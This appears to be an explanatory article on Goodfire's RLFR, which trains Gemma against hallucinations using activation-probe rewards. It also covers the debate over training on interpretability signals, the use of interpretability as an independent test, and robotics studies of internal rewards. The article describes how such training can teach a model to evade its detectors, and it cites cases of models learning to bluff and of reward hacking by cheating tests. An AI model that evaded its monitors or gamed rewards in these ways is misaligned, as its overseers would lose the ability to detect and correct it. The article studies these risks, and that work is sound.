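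3. Gemma decides what to do about the flagged claim. It can maintain the claim, retract it by admitting the error, or correct it with a replacement.
4. A reward probe grades the result. There is one for corrections and another for retractions.

In one answer, Gemma wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times. After the probes flagged the claim, the trained model added that he had won seven titles, all as a player.

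The original Gemma was bad at this task. It maintained 39% of the unsupported claims, and only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error without adding a new one. Its retractions succeeded 69% of the time, since a retraction only has to identify what is wrong. A model could therefore earn rewards by retracting everything. To prevent this, the researchers set a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions and adjusted how strongly they enforced it during training.

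If y is the text of an intervention, r(y) is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward for comparable attempts, then a simplified version of the training step is:

change in w ∝ (r(y) − r̄) × ∂ log P(y)/∂w

If the average reward is 0.5, training makes a correction that scores 0.8 more likely and one that scores 0.2 less likely. The update uses the derivative of the model's probability of writing the text. This derivative does not pass through the probe, so it contains no direct information about how to change the activations to raise the score.

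The reward probes also read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. Because the probes never read the trained model's own activations, the model can raise its reward only by writing different text. The original Gemma also judges the text directly as part of the reward, and the researchers add constraints to keep the interventions natural.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

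The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 held-out prompts. The table shows the breakdown, averaged over three training runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no corrections in the text | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 35% |
| After counting the claims that the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13% |

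A developer who released the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction, which comes from the changed weights alone.

The 35% comes from placing each correction in the answer while the model is still writing. The model then continues from text that includes the correction, which can stop it from building further claims on the error. The corrections may also make the model more careful in general.

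The last 13% comes from the corrections and retractions themselves. The probes caught about 5.4 of the 9.6 remaining false claims per answer, and the model resolved 58% of those, or about 3.1. But the probes also flagged about 0.9 true claims per answer, and the evaluation counts each true claim that the model then changes as a new error:

9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4

Before training, Gemma maintained more than a third of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, but after training it changed nearly all of them. The 60:40 target may be partly responsible, because it left no share for maintaining a claim. Most flagged claims are false, so changing them helps on average, but users sometimes see the model withdraw a correct statement.

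Much of the improvement does not require training. When the researchers gave the original Gemma the same monitoring and put its corrections in the text, hallucinations fell by about 31%. Most of this drop came from having corrections in the text, an effect Goodfire puts at 24.9% for the original model, even though few of the corrections were right. Hallucinations also fell by 31% with the trained model when the researchers kept its corrections out of the text.

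The 58% figure also includes a selection step. For each flagged claim, the trained model wrote 32 possible interventions. The system chose the most common action among them, then used the reward probes to pick the best example of that action. With only one attempt per claim, the overall reduction was still about 57%, calculated from the full results. Training therefore added about 26 percentage points to what monitoring achieved alone, which is a substantial gain but less than half of the 58%.

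The researchers suggest several reasons why a model might contain useful information about its errors but not use it. The model may not clearly identify the task as factual, since people also ask models to write fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the mechanisms that check facts may have little influence on those that generate the answer. The researchers did not test these explanations, so the experiment uses a finding about what activations contain without explaining why the model doesn't use that information itself.

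### Detection, side effects and cost

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the probes flag. With corrections in the text, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.56, so the probes missed 44% of the false claims that remained. Without corrections, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61.

On its own, the trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims. With corrections in the text, the number fell to 59.1. This drop explains only a small part of the improvement, because the share of claims that were false also fell, from about 28% to 16%.

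Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point, while MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Some of the other tests may have been insensitive to changes in ability, since the original Gemma scored 23.3% on a mathematics benchmark in the researchers' set-up, compared with the 83.8% Google had reported. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity and accuracy, it preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections in one answer caused the rest of the text to degenerate.

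Computing rewards with probes is much cheaper than fact-checking during training. The rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels for the probes, which required Gemini to check each of the millions of claims twice. A developer who reuses the probes could spread that cost over many training runs, but the saving on a single run would be smaller.

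A simpler alternative would be to prompt Gemma to grade its own interventions. The researchers compared the two methods on the untrained model, using either Gemma's written grades or the reward probes to choose among 256 candidates. The probes did better by nearly 15 percentage points, which suggests that the activations contained information missing from the written grades. But the probes had been trained on a large set of graded examples, and Gemma produced its grades without that training. A stricter baseline would be a small model trained on the same examples but given only the text. If it did as well as the probes, the graded examples would explain the gain, and access to the activations would have added little.

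Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. If it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake and the evaluation would count that as a success. The researchers reduced this risk by auditing samples by hand, but a different fact-checker would provide a more independent test.

### Why a detector can fall silent

The main objection to RLFR applies to any training that rewards a model when a detector finds nothing wrong. The model can earn the reward by behaving better, or by behaving badly in a way the detector does not recognise. The reward is the same in both cases, so it does not favour the better behaviour. In the second case, the detector's readings improve while the problem remains, and the developer loses a way of noticing it.

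The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022. Steven Byrnes's essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz later called training on interpretability signals "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, not on signals from the methods used to study how the model reached it.

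Training on outputs has the same weakness, since a model can learn to give answers that only look good to the grader. Critics of RLFR worry more about training on internal signals, because developers might then have nothing left to check the model with. In a reply to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one reader writes that developers who train on behaviour can still examine a model's written reasoning, and then its activations.

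### Goodfire's replies and the critics' answers

Goodfire agrees that simple versions of the idea, such as differentiating through the probe, fail. It groups the methods that have held up better under the principle of "not fighting backprop" (the procedure that computes gradients). RLFR passes no gradient through the probe, and the model can earn the reward more easily by fixing the claim.

The company's evidence is that the probes still worked on the trained model. Using the reward probes to select interventions gave equally good results with the original model's activations and the trained model's. Without corrections in the text, detection precision went from about 0.90 before training to 0.88 afterwards, and recall went from 0.62 to 0.61. Gemini checked the claims separately in the final evaluation, so a model that had only learned to satisfy the probes would not have made fewer false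 claims by that measure.

These results are encouraging for RLFR, but they do not show that probes keep working under training in general. Because the reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, training did not directly reward changes to the trained model's own activations. Training put even less pressure on the detection probes, which were not part of the reward. They would therefore probably have kept working even if probes are easy to defeat when training targets them.

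*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) supports this reading. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes taught models to bluff on problems that could not be answered from the information given. The researchers had fitted a probe to the original models to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, and they never trained against it. In 16 runs where the models' honesty collapsed, the probe still separated the two kinds of problem well, with an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.99. A probe can thus remain accurate while behaviour gets worse, as long as the model is not trained against it.

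In ten of those runs, the probe still gave unanswerable problems lower scores than answerable ones, but the scores had shifted so far that the average unanswerable problem fell on the "answerable" side of the original cutoff. A developer who used that cutoff would have missed most of the difference. Goodfire's cutoff of 0.7 still worked after training, so this problem did not affect RLFR, but other monitors might need recalibration.

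Neel Nanda gives a more general reason to think some uses could be safe. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that gradient descent usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn. The detector therefore has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on a task, but if the model can also do well by behaving as the developer wants, defeating the detector only needs to be harder than learning that behaviour.

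Hallucination is a favourable case by this standard, because admitting that a claim is wrong is easy for the model to learn and does not lower its RLFR reward. On a programming task, however, the model may earn a high score by cheating to pass the tests and have no honest solution available. Training would then put much stronger pressure on a cheating detector. Success with hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that a similar reward would prevent reward hacking or deception.

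Nanda and his critics also disagree about how much protection comes from keeping gradients out of the probe. One reader expects the opposite of what Goodfire hopes, because differentiating through a probe might defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach a model to avoid detection more broadly. Nanda replies that developers have already trained on reward models, which resemble probes because they are language models with a simple scoring layer that reads the last activations, and he sees no sign that this seriously damaged interpretability. He would rather test how easily a model can defeat a probe than guess. He says it is unknown how much harder a probe is to defeat without gradients, and whether a developer can fit a new probe after training against a frozen one.

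Another critic fears that companies will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, and thinks the burden of proof should instead fall on those who want to use the method. Nanda replies that independent researchers could demonstrate such hiding fairly easily, so more research would help to settle the matter. He also thinks companies are unlikely to adopt these methods soon because they would complicate large training systems, though one reader estimates that the necessary changes would take a few days.

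The method is moving closer to commercial use. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training language models, and published a reproduction of RLFR on it. A forum post from the same month, *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, defends the method against blanket objections. The post accepts that training on one source of information can make that source useless for monitoring, but argues that this could be worthwhile if others remain, and that the danger comes from training on every reliable source at once. A developer who follows this advice would have to decide in advance which sources to keep out of training.

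### A conditional defence based on human compassion

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about large language models. He thinks straightforward training on interpretability signals would almost certainly be a very bad idea for them, unless the tools become good enough to detect every harmful thought. But he thinks a different kind of AI could use such signals safely, because the human brain appears to do something similar.

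Byrnes gives the example of compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see it. He concludes that an innate reward system must respond to something inside the brain's learned model of the world. This is a form of training on internal signals, yet people don't generally learn to stop noticing that their friends are in pain.

He explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In a simplified version of his account, b is a list of numbers that represents a thought or plan, and w is a list of learned weights that determine how attractive it is:

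desirability = w · b

The reward system takes b as input, but the reward changes only w. Beliefs change through a separate process of predicting what will happen. If imagining a friend's suffering produces a negative reward, the person learns to dislike plans that lead to that suffering, but the reward does not directly push them towards falsely believing the friend is fine. Ordinary language models lack this division because the same weights support both what a model represents and what it does.

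Byrnes added a correction on 13 February 2026. The separation removes one direct route to the problem but leaves an indirect one. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans available, and a detector recognises only one. The reward would not create the unrecognised plan, but if the system happened to try that plan, the reward would make the system more likely to try it again.

The frozen copy in RLFR has a similar strength and weakness. Training cannot change the activations that produce the reward, so it cannot make the probes less accurate on a given text. However, if the model writes a false correction that the probes rate highly, training will reinforce it. The researchers accept that more training could eventually favour such corrections. They trained for about 360 steps, and most of the improvement had appeared by step 300.

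It is unclear how a developer could build the separation that Byrnes describes into a language model. One reader of his essay suggests gradient routing, so that rewards based on internal signals would update only the weights responsible for desires. The reader acknowledges that such weights may not exist and creating them could make the model less capable. Byrnes does not consider the human version very reliable. People can avoid situations or thoughts that would trigger an unpleasant feeling, and their social instincts often fail to make them behave well.

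### Keeping interpretability as an independent test

If training can make a detector unreliable, a developer might keep some detectors out of training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei proposes using ordinary alignment methods like a training set and interpretability like a test set. Machine-learning researchers test a model on data kept out of its training because it can do well on its training data simply by memorising it.

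He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to optimise production models directly on features or circuits, because the test is then no longer independent of training. He also thinks they should limit how often they use the test results to adjust a single training run, since each adjustment passes a little information from the test to the training process, even if nobody puts the detector into the reward.

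An invented example shows how repeated use weakens a test. Suppose an audit catches 90% of misaligned models, and a developer who fails the audit changes the training set-up and tries again. If every attempt produces a misaligned model and the audit's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The developer never trained on the audit, but about two-thirds of the time would still end up with a misaligned model that passes it. Real attempts would not be independent, and a developer who understands the cause of a failure may fix it properly. Still, the calculation shows why a record of failed audits matters as much as the final result.

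Amodei also hopes that developers will use interpretability as doctors use scans, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check again. This is in tension with keeping the test independent, because each cycle makes it somewhat less so. He thinks the test loses independence much more slowly this way than through direct training, but he does not say how many cycles would be too many.

Goodfire proposes to preserve an independent test by using different tools for training and testing. Tools used in training must need little compute because they run on every example, but tests of the finished model can be slower and more thorough. Sparse autoencoders could therefore guide training, while AI agents that investigate a model's internals could test it. The company also suggests testing with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

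Whether this works depends on how many problems both tools miss. Suppose there are 1,000 possible problems and each of two tools misses 100 of them. Training with the first tool removes the 900 problems it can detect. The table shows how the second tool would perform on the remaining 100.

| Relationship between the tools | Missed by the second tool, out of all 1,000 | Missed out of the 100 left after training |
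|---|---|---|
| Unrelated blind spots | 100 | 10 |
| Mostly shared blind spots | 100 | 80 |

The second tool looks equally good in both cases when tested on ordinary models, and the difference appears only on models trained with the first tool. To support the proposal, researchers would need to plant known problems in a model, train it with one set of tools, and measure how many of the surviving problems the other set finds.

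Goodfire admits that overlap is likely. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so they could all fail on a model that stores information differently. The company therefore places more hope in activation oracles and similar tools, which make fewer assumptions about the form of a representation. It describes all these solutions as hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them near the training of a frontier model.

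RLFR provides only a limited test of the idea. The detection probes were separate from the reward probes and continued to work, but all four probes read activations from the same model, were trained on Gemini's labels, and detected closely related things. A more informative experiment would apply a very different tool, such as an activation oracle, to a model whose own activations had been under optimization pressure.

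It is also unclear how much independence is worth protecting at present. Nanda says researchers have no lie detectors he trusts, and he considers interpretability's value as a test set unsettled. *AuditBench* supports his caution, since tools that read activations often helped an auditing agent less than simpler tools did. But Anthropic already runs monitors based on internal activity in production, so training that made activations harder to read could weaken existing safeguards. A test that is unreliable today could also become important later, and developers might not be able to restore its independence once they have built training around the same signals.

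### When the reward rises and the robot fails

An internal reward can fail because the model learns to evade the detector, or because the signal never measured the right thing. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 robotics paper, is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise it.

The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm, and tested it in simulation. Robots get little feedback while they work, since success often becomes clear only at the end of a task. Internal features could provide feedback during the task if they indicated whether the robot was doing well. Some features looked promising because they varied with the task and the stage the robot had reached, and were associated with success in a small pilot experiment.

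The researchers then had the model propose several short sequences of actions and chose the one with the highest feature reward. This produced much higher rewards than choosing at random. The table shows how often the robot completed its task from the same four starting points.

| Way of choosing actions | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal procedure | 4 of 4 |
| The researchers' own sampling procedure | 3 of 4 |
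| Highest reward from the chosen features | 1 of 4 |
| Highest reward from random features | 1 of 4 |
| Random choice | 1 of 4 |

The experiment did not change any weights, so the robot's model could not have learned to fool the detector. The features were associated with success when the robot acted normally, but selecting actions for those features did not make it succeed.

Four episodes per method are too few to measure the difference precisely. Octo's normal procedure succeeded in all four of its runs and the feature reward in one of four. If the two methods worked equally well, chance would split five successes this way about 7% of the time. The control with random features is more informative, and it provides no evidence that the researchers' choice of features helped, even though those features had looked meaningful when they examined them.

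Other robotics research has had better results. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict success and similar outcomes in models that turn images and instructions into a robot's actions. The researchers compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step to check that the probes were not just recognising the task or how much time had passed. For one model, Pi0.5, the probes still ranked about 92% of pairs correctly, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

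When Zhang and colleagues used such a probe to choose between possible actions, the robot's success rate at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. Success also improved on a wine rack task, but not on every task, and generating the alternative actions took extra computing power. Like the Octo experiment, this one left the model's weights unchanged, so it does not show what would happen if the robot were trained on the probe's score.

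The two robotics studies used different models and tasks, but the way each obtained its internal signal may also explain their different results. Zhang and colleagues trained their probe on labelled outcomes and checked it against obvious shortcuts. The Octo experiment used features from an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations, and the researchers linked those features to success afterwards. RLFR is closer to Zhang and colleagues' successful approach, because its probes learned from claims and corrections that Gemini had checked. This suggests that a developer should choose an internal reward for how well it predicts a verified outcome, rather than rely on a convincing feature label, and then keep checking that outcome as the reward rises.
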